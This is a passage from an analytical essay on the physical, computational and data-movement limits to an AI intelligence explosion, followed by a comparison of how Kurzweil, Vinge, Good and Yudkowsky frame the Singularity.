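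Lloyd gives a lower figure for ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and took part in 10¹⁵ operations a second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. But if each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the whole Earth. So heat would limit a conventional computer long before the Margolus–Levitin bound did. Small quantum computers already switch their bits at the maximum speed for the energy involved, but that energy is tiny.

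### How much room is left

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use limits like these to estimate how much further effective compute could grow in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they call a rough research note. It covers three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production, and sets aside human obstacles such as regulation.

The estimate for chips starts from Landauer's limit of 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one must erase at least 8 bits. Rounding this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, which left room for a 3-million-fold improvement. Epoch AI expects the current type of chip to improve only about 200-fold, so most of the possible improvement would require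 new technology.

Using a 2026 chip changes little. The remaining gap is 6.2 orders of magnitude if the chip does twice as many operations per joule as the 2025 chips, and 5.8 if it does five times as many. The figure of ten erasures matters more. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains about 300 logic gates, most of which discard information. If each gate erased one bit, the limit would be about 10¹⁸ operations per joule, only five orders of magnitude above the 2025 chips. The published estimate therefore assumes that most of the work inside the multiplier is reversible. Fully reversible computing would raise the limit further.

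Davidson and colleagues estimate how far chip production could grow from the amount of energy AI could use. Data centres use 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10 to 20 per cent of that, so AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. Their share could rise about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together these allow a 300,000-fold increase, which Davidson and colleagues round down to five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's energy in space would allow a further nine orders of magnitude.

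The software step is the weakest. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. They guessed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, assuming the jump from GPT-4 would be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, human learning would be 100,000 times more efficient than GPT-6's training.

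Davidson and colleagues then argue that the brain is far from the limit. People spend little of their lives studying, and often from poor material. Evolution found the brain's methods by blind search, and those methods have to work within a skull. They think better data and methods could add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17. The figure of 13 is the midpoint of that range.

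Other reasonable starting assumptions give quite different answers:

| Assumption | Room for software, in orders of magnitude | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9–17 | 13 |
| Training GPT-6 took 10²⁷ operations | 7–15 | 11 |
| The brain does 10¹⁶ operations a second, as Kurzweil estimated, instead of about 10¹⁵ | 8–16 | 12 |
| GPT-6 learns as much as 1,000 people do in their lifetimes | 6–14 | 10 |
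| All three changes | 3–11 | 7 |

The 1,000 people in the fourth row are only an illustration, but a leading model does know far more than any one person, so comparing its training with a single lifetime makes the training look more wasteful than it is. On the other hand, Davidson and colleagues count only gains in training efficiency, and other software gains would add to the total.

If training became 13 orders of magnitude more efficient, the midpoint of the range, a model as good as GPT-6 would need only 10¹⁶ operations, which a single one-kilowatt chip from 2025 could do in a second. If the model had to read a million books of 100,000 words each, it could use only 100,000 operations per word, whereas today's leading models use billions. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but the lower half of the range seems more plausible for a model that has to know a great deal.

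Adding the orders of magnitude gives the total for each kind of explosion:

| Kind of explosion | Sum | Total | Total if software has room for 9 or 17 | Doublings in the main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 13 | 9 or 17 | 43 |
| AI-technology | 13 + 6 | 19 | 15 or 23 | 63 |
| Full-stack, on Earth's energy | 13 + 6 + 5 | 24 | 20 or 28 | 80 |
| Full-stack, on all the Sun's energy | 13 + 6 + 5 + 9 | 33 | 29 or 37 | 110 |

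### Problems that no program can solve

Some problems can't be solved by any amount of computing power. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what a program does. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that no general test can therefore show whether an arbitrary program is very intelligent, although a self-improving system has to evaluate its successors somehow.

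He grants that this is less of a problem for programs designed for a purpose. The online post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* adds that the theorems allow a test that sometimes returns "don't know". A system needs to analyse only the few programs it is considering, and it can drop any that it can't understand. AI companies likewise rely on tests instead of proofs. The theorems are a bigger obstacle to guaranteeing that every successor will be safe.

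Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that self-improvement is impossible. Suppose that a program can't solve some problem, but can rewrite itself into one that can. Then the original program could solve the problem by first rewriting itself, which contradicts the assumption. But this shows only that the original could reach the solution through its successor, which could still be faster or more useful.

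Yampolskiy reports a result by Matt Mahoney that limits how much information a self-improving program can gain on its own. Suppose a program writes a second version, which writes a third, and so on, with no information from outside. Anyone who has the first program and the number *n* can recreate version *n* by running the chain. So version *n* contains at most about log *n* bits of information that the first one lacked, or about 20 bits after a million versions. This kind of information isn't the same as ability, since a short program could play perfect chess if it had enough time. But the result gives good reason to think that a system cut off from the world would learn very little about it. AI developers avoid this limit by supplying new data and running experiments.

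*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster. If it were run on its own code, it might become 20 per cent faster the first time and 3 per cent faster the second, and it would soon stop improving. The same would probably happen to an agent that edits only its own harness, but not to an AI that can discover new methods.

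### Problems that take too long

A more serious argument concerns problems that computers can solve, but only very slowly. The standard example is 3-SAT. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains it with switches. Each rule on a list names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The problem is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about 1,000 settings, and a few hundred have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

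Computer scientists put a problem in the class P if some program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. They put it in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. 3-SAT is in NP and is "NP-hard", which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, and so that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

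Many design and planning problems are NP-hard. For example, laying out a circuit board involves a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of points. Sceptics infer that a self-improving AI would soon face problems where extra intelligence helps little. Yampolskiy argues that if P and NP differ, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and that better approximations will come from more hardware.

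This argument would be strong if AI had to solve such problems by trying every setting. Each extra switch doubles the work, so a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only ten more switches in the same time. The 13 orders of magnitude in the software estimate would add 43 switches, and all 33 would add 110.

The main reply is that AI rarely needs the perfect answer. A chip whose wires are 1 per cent longer than the minimum is almost as good as the best one, and engineers have improved chips for decades without solving their layout problems exactly. Also, "NP-hard" describes the worst cases of a problem, and real cases usually have regularities that make them easier.

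Finding a mathematical proof of limited length is NP-hard in general, so an AI shouldn't be able to find every such proof quickly. Yet according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), an OpenAI model solved about a tenth of roughly 4,000 open problems, using around three hours of computing for each one solved. This is consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns all possible statements, because mathematicians are interested in only a small and unusual subset of them.

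Approximation has limits as well. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard fast method guarantees is NP-hard. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method always gets at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number, and no fast method can guarantee more unless P equals NP. For this problem, the limit weakens the reply only slightly, because a system that already gets 87.8 per cent can gain at most another 14 per cent, and on typical networks the method often does better than its guarantee.

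### AI refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis

We can't tell how hard the hard problems are from the claim that P and NP differ. Sceptics need a stronger claim, and the usual one was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. They proposed that the time needed for the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of switches, *n*. Better methods might replace 2ⁿ with 1.3ⁿ or 1.1ⁿ, but there would be some base above 1 that no method could beat.

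In October 2026, AI showed that this is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Ryan Williams of MIT led the effort to understand the proof and recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi to help. Impagliazzo called OpenAI's first version completely unreadable, according to 许, and the group wrote a clearer one before publication. An internal Claude model also found a refutation. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that also counts how many settings satisfy the rules.

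As Aaronson describes it, the time OpenAI's method takes grows roughly like *e* to the power *n*/√(log *n*), which is eventually slower growth than any fixed base above 1 raised to the power *n*. Taken at face value, with no other constants, the formula gives fewer steps than the older methods, which take about 1.31ⁿ, only above about a million switches. At that size, both would need a number of steps with more than 100,000 digits. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) rightly notes that the refutation neither shows that P equals NP nor provides a practical shortcut for every hard problem. P versus NP is still open, and Aaronson doubts that its absence from OpenAI's October results was for lack of trying.

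Other hardness assumptions were disproved in the same month, with similarly small practical effects. An Anthropic model supplied the main idea for a method that solves 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, in about *n*^1.9992 steps. Researchers had long believed that the problem needed about *n*² steps. For a list of a billion numbers, the new method saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, and its overheads could easily outweigh that saving.

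The refutation removes the most precise version of the sceptics' argument but leaves a weaker one. If P and NP differ, exact solutions to large, hard problems will remain out of reach. The refutation does more to weaken the case for trusting limits that rest on conjectures. Experts had looked for a faster method for 3-SAT for decades, and many had taken their failure as evidence that none existed. The limits that Turing and Landauer found don't have this weakness, because they rest on proofs or well-tested physics.

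### What a distant ceiling does to the climb

Physical limits rule out endless growth. On the main estimate, even a full-stack explosion that used all the Sun's energy would end after about 110 doublings, unless reversible computing or other stars allowed more.

How much a ceiling slows growth before then depends on the shape of the curve. In the S-curve described earlier, growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If the ceiling is 13 orders of magnitude above the starting level, a millionfold rise would reach only a ten-millionth of it, and growth would be almost as fast as it would be without a limit. Almost all of the slowdown would come in the last order of magnitude.

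Research might instead follow a curve whose growth rate depends on how many orders of magnitude are left before the limit. A thousandfold rise would then reduce the growth rate by nearly a quarter, and a millionfold rise by nearly half. Growth would still be fast, but the limit would slow it from the start. Which curve research follows depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, not on physics.

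Even if software could improve by only 3 orders of magnitude instead of 13, training could become 1,000 times as efficient. At the recent rate of about threefold a year, that improvement would take a little over six years, but it could happen much faster in an intelligence explosion.

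## How signal speed and memory limit a large mind

Energy and matter limit how much computing a machine can do in total. A single mind also needs its parts to share results, and no signal can travel faster than light. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second. A 3-gigahertz chip completes three cycles in that time, so light travels about 10 centimetres per cycle. Real signals are slower, at about two-thirds of the speed of light in optical fibre and often less in a chip's wires.

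### What changes when a computer grows

If a spherical computer filled evenly with processors doubles in radius, it holds eight times as many processors, which give off eight times as much heat. The surface through which the heat must leave is only four times as large, so each square metre must shed twice as much heat. Signals also take twice as long to cross the computer. At ten times the radius, it has 1,000 times as many processors, 100 times the surface and 10 times the delay.

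| Machine | Width | Time for light to cross | Cycles of a 3-gigahertz chip in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 3 cm | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.3 |
| Data centre | 300 m | 1 microsecond | 3,000 |
| Earth-sized computer | 12,700 km | 42 milliseconds | 130 million |
| Jupiter-sized computer | 140,000 km | 0.47 seconds | 1.4 billion |

Signals take roughly 1 to 10 milliseconds to cross the human brain, and light travels 300 to 3,000 kilometres in that time. A machine the size of a country could therefore be as closely connected as a brain, but only if its parts worked as slowly as neurons.

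Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, worked out how signal delays affect computers the size of planets, which futurists call Jupiter brains. He measured connectedness by the number of processing cycles a signal takes to cross the system, which is the system's length divided by the product of the signal speed and the cycle time. For a brain 0.1 metres long, with signals travelling at 100 metres a second and a cycle time of one millisecond, a crossing takes about 1 cycle.

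A human mind acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second. Sandberg therefore estimated that a software mind thinking at human speed could be at most 30,000 kilometres across, the distance light travels in a tenth of a second. By the same reasoning, a mind that thought 1,000 times as fast could be at most 30 kilometres across, and one that thought a million times as fast could be at most 30 metres across.

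A mind larger than this can either wait for its most distant parts before each new thought, which makes it slower, or let its parts work on their own and exchange results occasionally. The brain already works partly in the second way. Low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and people often become aware of an action only several hundred milliseconds after the brain has started it. Sandberg suggests that a much larger mind could have more such levels, with quick local modules at the bottom and a very slow top level. Whether to call the result one mind or a society eventually becomes a matter of taste.

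### Heat, wiring and gravity

For a compact machine, heat can be a tighter limit than delay. Sandberg's later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, calculates the largest sphere that could cool itself by radiation alone at 3,600 kelvins, the temperature at which he expects molecular matter to melt. If the sphere gave off as much heat per cubic centimetre as a computer chip, its radius would be 29 centimetres. At the heat density of a human brain, the radius would be 2 kilometres. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so at 350 kelvins, which today's chips can survive, the radius at brain heat density would be only 18 centimetres.

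Pumping coolant through the interior helps, but the pipes take up room. In Sandberg's calculation, the volume left for processors in a large sphere grows only with the square of the radius, so pipes fill most of any volume added by further growth.

A slower machine can be larger and do more computing in total. With one proposed type of circuit, cutting the speed to 3 per cent cuts the heat to a thousandth, and the sphere's radius can grow from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The larger machine does about 30 million times as much computing, although each processor is 30 times slower and signals take 1,000 times as long to cross the sphere. A large, cold, slow machine is therefore best for maximising total computation, while a small one is better for running a single quick mind.

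Sandberg's 1999 study gives a detailed design for a large, cold machine called Zeus, a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. At its working temperature of 4 kelvins, it can radiate only about 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten nuclear reactors. Its processors switch every trillionth of a second, so a signal takes about 60 billion cycles to cross it. Each processor has about 100 links, nearly all of them to its neighbours, but the few long links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors. The processors would form a layer 1,350 metres thick over an interior of cables, much as the brain's grey matter covers its white matter.

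Zeus is also close to the largest size that gravity allows for a solid ball of diamond. Beyond a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, the pressure at the centre would break the bonds between the atoms. A structure half as dense could be twice as wide, so a computer the size of Jupiter would have to be much less dense.

### How much memory fits, and how long it takes to reach

The loosest physical limit on memory is the Bekenstein bound, after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein:

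*I* ≤ 2π*ER*/(*ħc* ln 2)

Here *I* is the number of bits, *E* is the total energy (including the energy in the mass), *R* is the radius of a sphere containing the system, *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *c* is the speed of light. The bound exists because quantum mechanics makes it impossible to distinguish very similar states, so a limited region with limited energy has only a finite number of distinguishable states. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

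Lloyd found a much lower figure for the same kilogram and litre, about 2 × 10³¹ bits. He assumed that all the mass had turned into radiation and counted the states the radiation could be in. A memory of *m* bits has 2ᵐ possible states, so the number of states gives the number of bits. A kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus would hold far less, but still about a trillion times as much as a one-terabyte drive, so memory could still grow a great deal.

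Reaching all that memory quickly is harder, because bits take up space. If memory of a fixed density fills a sphere, 1,000 times as much memory makes the furthest bits ten times as far away and the delay in reaching them ten times as long. On a flat chip, 100 times as much memory has the same effect. Denser memory shortens the distances, but at any given density a larger memory is slower to search. Designers therefore put a small amount of very fast memory next to the processor and keep larger, slower stores further away.

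Reading the entire memory takes even longer. Lloyd considers a memory of 10²³ bits read through a single connection at 10¹² bits a second. One full pass would take 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,000 years, though Lloyd's own rough figure is 10,000. A usable machine would need an enormous number of connections working at once.

In an extremely fast computer, signal delays matter even over short distances. In Lloyd's one-kilogram, one-litre computer, a bit could flip about 10 billion times while a signal crossed the machine. Most of the work would therefore have to be parallel, with each region computing on its own. A signal could cross in about the time of one flip only if the computer were compressed into a black hole.

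### Where moving data limits today's AI

AI companies already have trouble moving data, at scales far below any of these. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses the H100, an Nvidia chip, as its main example. The H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. To run at full speed, it has to use each number hundreds of times.

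It can do this when it multiplies large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, takes *n*³ multiplications but moves only about 3*n*² numbers, and the H100 takes equal time for both when *n* is about 900. When more chips share a training run, each gets a smaller piece of the table. Halving the side of a piece cuts the multiplications to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so each multiplication needs twice as much data movement. The chips also have to send one another their partial results.

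Companies can give each chip more to do by enlarging the batch, the amount of text a model processes before it updates its weights. But beyond a certain batch size, more text barely improves the update.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that in a three-month training run with 2024 technology, chips start to lose much of their efficiency above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. The cause is limited bandwidth, the amount of data that a connection can carry per second. A company can still go faster by buying more chips, although each chip does less. At about 2 × 10³¹ operations, delay becomes the limit, and adding chips can't make a larger run possible. Sandberg cites the network engineer David Clark, who said that money can cure bandwidth problems but not delay, because the speed of light is fixed.

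The second figure follows from counting the steps that have to happen one after another:

1. The example model has 100 blocks. Each needs two multiplications of tables on the way forward and two on the way back, and each of these takes at least 9 microseconds.
2. One update of the weights therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and three months has room for about 2.2 billion updates.
3. At 4 million tokens (pieces of words) per update, the model can read about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
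4. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens for each of the model's weights, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ weights.
5. Training takes six operations per weight per token, or about 2 × 10³¹ in total.

Most of the 9-microsecond delay comes from overheads in the chips, software and network. The speed of light accounts for little of it, since light would travel 2.7 kilometres in that time. The largest possible run is inversely proportional to the square of the delay, so cutting the delay to a tenth would allow a run 100 times as large. Light would then cover only 270 metres in that time, about the length of a large data centre, so further cuts would gain little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore think better connections could increase the largest possible run by at most two orders of magnitude. If useful batch sizes grow faster with scale than they assumed, chips could stay efficient up to about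 3 × 10³³ operations, though they consider this rather optimistic.

The largest possible training run also grows with the square of the training time. A laboratory that cut training from three months to nine days could use at most a hundredth as many operations, however many chips it had. This creates a conflict for a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which would want both shorter generation times and ever larger training runs.

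At 2024's growth rate, the largest training runs would reach the first threshold around 2027 and the second around 2031. Money may run out between the two, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that 10³⁰ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. Neither threshold applies to AI progress as a whole, because better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations, and thousands of copies of a finished model can do research in parallel while exchanging very little data.

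### Training across distant sites

Few sites can supply enough electricity for the largest training runs, so companies have begun to spread these runs over several sites. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) warns that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometres can leave chips waiting for data. A signal takes about half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through fibre. Connections between sites also carry less data. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) puts the bandwidth inside a data centre at over 400 gigabits a second, compared with less than 10 over ordinary networks.

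The most promising remedy is for chips to communicate less. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), groups of chips train mostly on their own and occasionally combine their results. In simulations, this method needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than standard training. In a real test with a model of 12 billion weights, distant sites could exchange results within the time of one computing step, so no chips had to wait.

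Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because the machine that trains the model must keep sending new weights to the machines that run it on practice tasks. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that a system that sent all the weights lost 83 per cent of its output as data centres on other continents joined. For a model with 8 billion weights, sending only the changed weights took 0.25 seconds, compared with 17.3 seconds to send all of them over the same connection.

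These models are small by the standards of leading laboratories, so the methods may work less well at full size. If the methods do scale, they would mainly ease the shortage of bandwidth. They would do less to ease the limit from delay, because a model's layers still have to run in order.

### Loosemore and Goertzel's answers

After a workshop on intelligence explosions, Sandberg asked an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself. He suggested seven factors: economic growth, investment, the gathering of evidence, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and light delay. The AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel argued in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) that none of these would be likely to prevent an explosion. Their threshold for an explosion was fairly low, since they would count a rise from human level to 100 or 1,000 times that level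 even if it took a century.

Their answer on light delay is that evolution had to build brains from slow biological parts. Electronic signals are so much faster that a thousandfold speed-up should be possible before the speed of light matters. It would matter sooner only if the brain were at two unrelated limits at once, which would be a strange coincidence. This argument holds up well, as Sandberg estimates that a mind running at 1,000 times human speed could still be 30 kilometres across, far larger than any data centre.

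They expect bandwidth between AIs to matter little because research divides into many separate problems, which seems right for most of the work. They concede that bandwidth within an AI could limit its working memory if everything in that memory had to connect to everything else. Attention, a component of today's language models, works this way. It compares each token with all the earlier ones, so ten times as much text takes about 100 times as many comparisons.

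Loosemore and Goertzel reply that even then an AI could speed up by several orders of magnitude just by running faster, since neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond. But computer chips already run at billions of cycles a second, and their clock speeds have risen little since the mid-2000s. AI developers have already used most of the speedup that Loosemore and Goertzel are counting on, and an H100 often has to wait for data from its memory.

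They treat the remaining factors more briefly. Governments and companies would invest heavily in the first human-level AI, whatever the state of the economy. If its software proved too complex to improve, the AI could run on faster hardware. If it needed a supercomputer, the shortage of such machines would slow only the early stages.

Their argument about experiments is less convincing. Laboratories complain about a shortage of good scientists, not about the slowness of nature, so the two argue that experiments can't also be at their maximum speed, except by coincidence. Yet a sensible laboratory divides its budget so that an extra dollar achieves about as much whether it is spent on scientists or on experiments. Both should then be scarce, without any coincidence. It is still unsettled whether computing power is such a bottleneck in AI research.

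### Turning hardware limits into a limit on growth

Jafari and colleagues try to calculate how far hardware can hold back self-improvement. In simplified notation, their limit is

d*A*/d*t* ≤ Φ(*A*) × σ × (the smallest of three rates)

where *A* is capability and Φ(*A*) describes how much present capability helps with further improvement. The three rates, all in bits per second, are how many bits the power supply and cooling allow a facility to erase, how many its outside connections can carry, and how many can pass to and from its memory. The constant σ is the largest gain in capability that one bit can bring.

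The first rate, set by Landauer's limit, is about 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures a second for a gigawatt of usable power at room temperature. A million H100s, which need roughly a gigawatt, can move about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bits a second to and from their main memory. This memory limit is about 10 billion times lower, so present hardware would always reach it first.

Even if the three rates never grow, the formula allows capability to become infinite at a definite date when Φ(*A*) is proportional to *A*², as in the power-law model. To rule this out, Jafari and colleagues also need an assumption about returns to capability, such as that Φ(*A*) rises no faster than in proportion to *A*. Much of the disagreement between believers and sceptics is about that assumption.

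A second problem is that holding σ constant leaves out much of what recursive self-improvement would do, because a better algorithm gets more capability out of each bit. If σ rises as the AI improves, the increase belongs in Φ(*A*), where it could push growth above the proportional case. The formula also gives a bit fetched from memory the same maximum value as a bit erased inside a chip, although a chip can do hundreds of multiplications with every byte it fetches.

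Jafari and colleagues don't fit the formula to any data, so it doesn't yet give a numerical cap for any real laboratory. It is more useful as a guide to controlling improvement. Even if nobody knows the exact shape of Φ, an operator can slow improvement by limiting a facility's power or bandwidth, which directly lowers the smallest rate.

### Which limits come first

| Limit | When it matters | What would ease it |
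|---|---|---|
| Moving data between memory and processor | Now | Memory closer to the processor, larger batches |
| Bandwidth between chips | Now between distant sites, above about 10²⁸ operations within one | Faster connections, less frequent exchanges |
| Steps that must happen in order | Around 10³¹ operations in a three-month run | Larger batches, models with fewer layers, lower overheads |
| Light delay inside a data centre | Once other delays have fallen about tenfold | Denser machines, or splitting the work |
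| Light delay across a mind at human speed | Above about 30,000 km | Slower thought, or more independent parts |
| Gravity | Solid machines larger than the Earth | Lighter structures |
| Bekenstein bound | Never in practice, because other limits on memory are far lower | Nothing known |

The limits in the first three rows make very large training runs expensive and cap the size of the model a laboratory can train in a given time. They do much less to stop AI systems from multiplying the amount of research, since copies that work separately need little bandwidth and can tolerate long delays. An intelligence explosion under these limits would more likely consist of many loosely connected systems than of one large mind.

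## How the two framings differ in assumptions and rhetoric

Limits on energy, signal speed and memory rule out endless growth, but most people who forecast the Singularity or an intelligence explosion expect growth to stop at some point, so these limits refute neither idea. The two ideas differ in what causes the change and in what could prove them wrong. The Singularity has two columns in the table because Yudkowsky (2007) rightly separated Kurzweil's accelerating change from Vinge's event horizon.

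| Question | Singularity as accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Singularity as event horizon (Vinge) | Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the change? | Each technology supplies better tools for making the next | Minds more intelligent than any human | AI that gets better at improving AI |
| Does it require self-improving AI? | Only once progress outruns human researchers | No, enhanced humans could also start it | Yes in current usage, though Yudkowsky's 2007 version also allowed for enhanced brains |
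| Is there a date? | 2029 for human-level AI, 2045 for the Singularity | Between 2005 and 2030 | No |
| Can people predict what follows? | Largely, by extending trends | No | The direction, but few details |
| Is growth bounded? | Yes, by distant physical limits | The claim doesn't depend on it | Yes in most versions, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as infinite |
| What would refute it? | Computing per dollar stalls and no new method takes over | Superhuman minds arrive and people can still foresee events | AI does all AI research and progress doesn't speed up |

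Kurzweil's version of the Singularity is the easiest to prove wrong, because it comes with dates and a published curve. Vinge gave dates too, but nobody can test whether the future becomes unforeseeable until superhuman minds exist. The intelligence explosion has no date, so its defenders can always say it hasn't happened yet. But laboratories can measure the feedback that is supposed to drive it. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure it and estimated it at 9 per cent, against a threshold of 15 per cent.

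### Three strong claims that conflict

Yudkowsky gives each school a core claim and a strong claim. The core claim of accelerating change is that technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, while people expect the future to bring only roughly as much change as they have already seen. The strong claim adds that this acceleration follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

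The core claim of the event horizon view is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future much stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because predicting a superhuman mind would take a mind at least as smart.

The core claim behind the intelligence explosion is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, and machines become orders of magnitude more powerful than people before physical limits stop them.

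The core claims are compatible. Technology speeds up until it produces smarter minds, which make the future strange and can also improve themselves. But the strong claims conflict, as Yudkowsky's example of extending Moore's law to 2099 shows when it is worked through with numbers.

Suppose machines reach human level in 2029 and someone extends Moore's law from there to 2099. At one doubling every two years, the forecast is 35 doublings, or an increase of about 34 billion times. This assumes that machines doing the research don't shorten the two-year doubling time. If they work 1,000 times as fast as people and nothing else holds them up, they do two years of work in about 18 hours and finish all 35 doublings in less than four weeks. Even if factories and experiments stretch each doubling to a month, the computers forecast for 2099 arrive within three years.

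Every point on Kurzweil's curve so far comes from human research. He can argue that the curve already allows for machine researchers, since he expects them to take over and keep the acceleration going. But he can't use the existing data to predict how steep the curve will be after that change, so he loses the precision of the strong claim.

The explosion and the event horizon also conflict, because "machines will surge far past us" is itself a prediction about superhuman minds. This conflict is easier to resolve. Yudkowsky illustrates the event horizon with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it did. Yet a weak player can confidently predict that Deep Blue will win, because everyone knows what a chess computer is trying to do. With a superhuman AI whose goals nobody has established, even the outcome might be hard to foresee, so the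 weaker form of Vinge's claim still has some force.

### What the black hole suggests

"Singularity" and "event horizon" both carry associations from black-hole physics, where they name different things. A singularity is where the equations of general relativity give infinite values. An event horizon is the boundary around it, and nothing inside that boundary can escape, not even light. Vinge's wall across the future resembles the horizon, while growth to infinity resembles the singularity. Musk used a third property, irreversibility, in January 2026. According to LaPresse (2026), he called the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon".

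The event horizon metaphor also suits people who expect no visible break, because according to general relativity, an astronaut who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon. Altman opens *The Gentle Singularity*, his essay of June 2025, by announcing that humanity is past the event horizon and that life is so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Ordinary daily life is therefore evidence against Kurzweil's rupture but fits Altman's version. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, if the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, people can treat each new AI capability as another sign that it has arrived.

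The black hole metaphor makes it easy to overlook that people are making decisions about AI. Someone who falls past a black hole's horizon can't turn back, but AI companies decide whether to buy more chips, train the next model and release it, and governments can interfere at each stage. Some of these decisions may become hard to reverse, but an argument for that would have to be about competition or loss of control rather than the physics of black holes.

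The capital letter in "the Singularity" has a similar effect. It makes the term a proper name, like the Renaissance, and suggests a single event that either has or hasn't happened, whereas in mathematics a singularity is an ordinary feature, and a function may have several. But AI could change mathematics in one year, programming in another and medicine twenty years later. Ord, who uses the term only for a vertical asymptote in a model, finds that futurists often use it "with an almost mystical undertone".

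### The comparison with religious prophecy

Critics have long mocked the Singularity as "the rapture of the nerds", and the comparison has some basis. Like many prophets, Kurzweil expects a transformation within the lifetime of his younger readers, after which people overcome death. This hope gives believers a motive to accept weak evidence, and it may help explain why the predicted dates are so often some way off but still soon enough to matter to the person predicting them.

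Yudkowsky calls the religious reading "Apocalyptism" and treats it as a fourth meaning of the Singularity. He says people invent it after reading a blog post about a newspaper article. They learn of "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing" but none of the three arguments, and conclude that it is "geek religion". His complaint is fair, because a claim can resemble a religious one and still be true, as a forecast of nuclear war can resemble the Book of Revelation. Kurzweil also published his data and bet money on his prediction for 2029, so ordinary evidence can prove him wrong.

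The defence works only for people who have an argument. Yudkowsky holds that a school of thought needs premises and conclusions as well as a definition, and he applied this test to fellow futurists. The Extropians, a movement of technological optimists, once defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. Yudkowsky asked what followed from this definition and concluded that nothing did. Several of the definitions that company heads offered in 2026 also lead to no conclusions.

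### What the chain reaction suggests

"Explosion" seems the more sober word because Good attached it to a mechanism and it doesn't suggest infinity. Explosions end, as the Hiroshima bomb's did when it blew itself apart after splitting less than 2 per cent of its uranium. But the chain reaction behind the image brings two assumptions, one about thresholds and one about speed.

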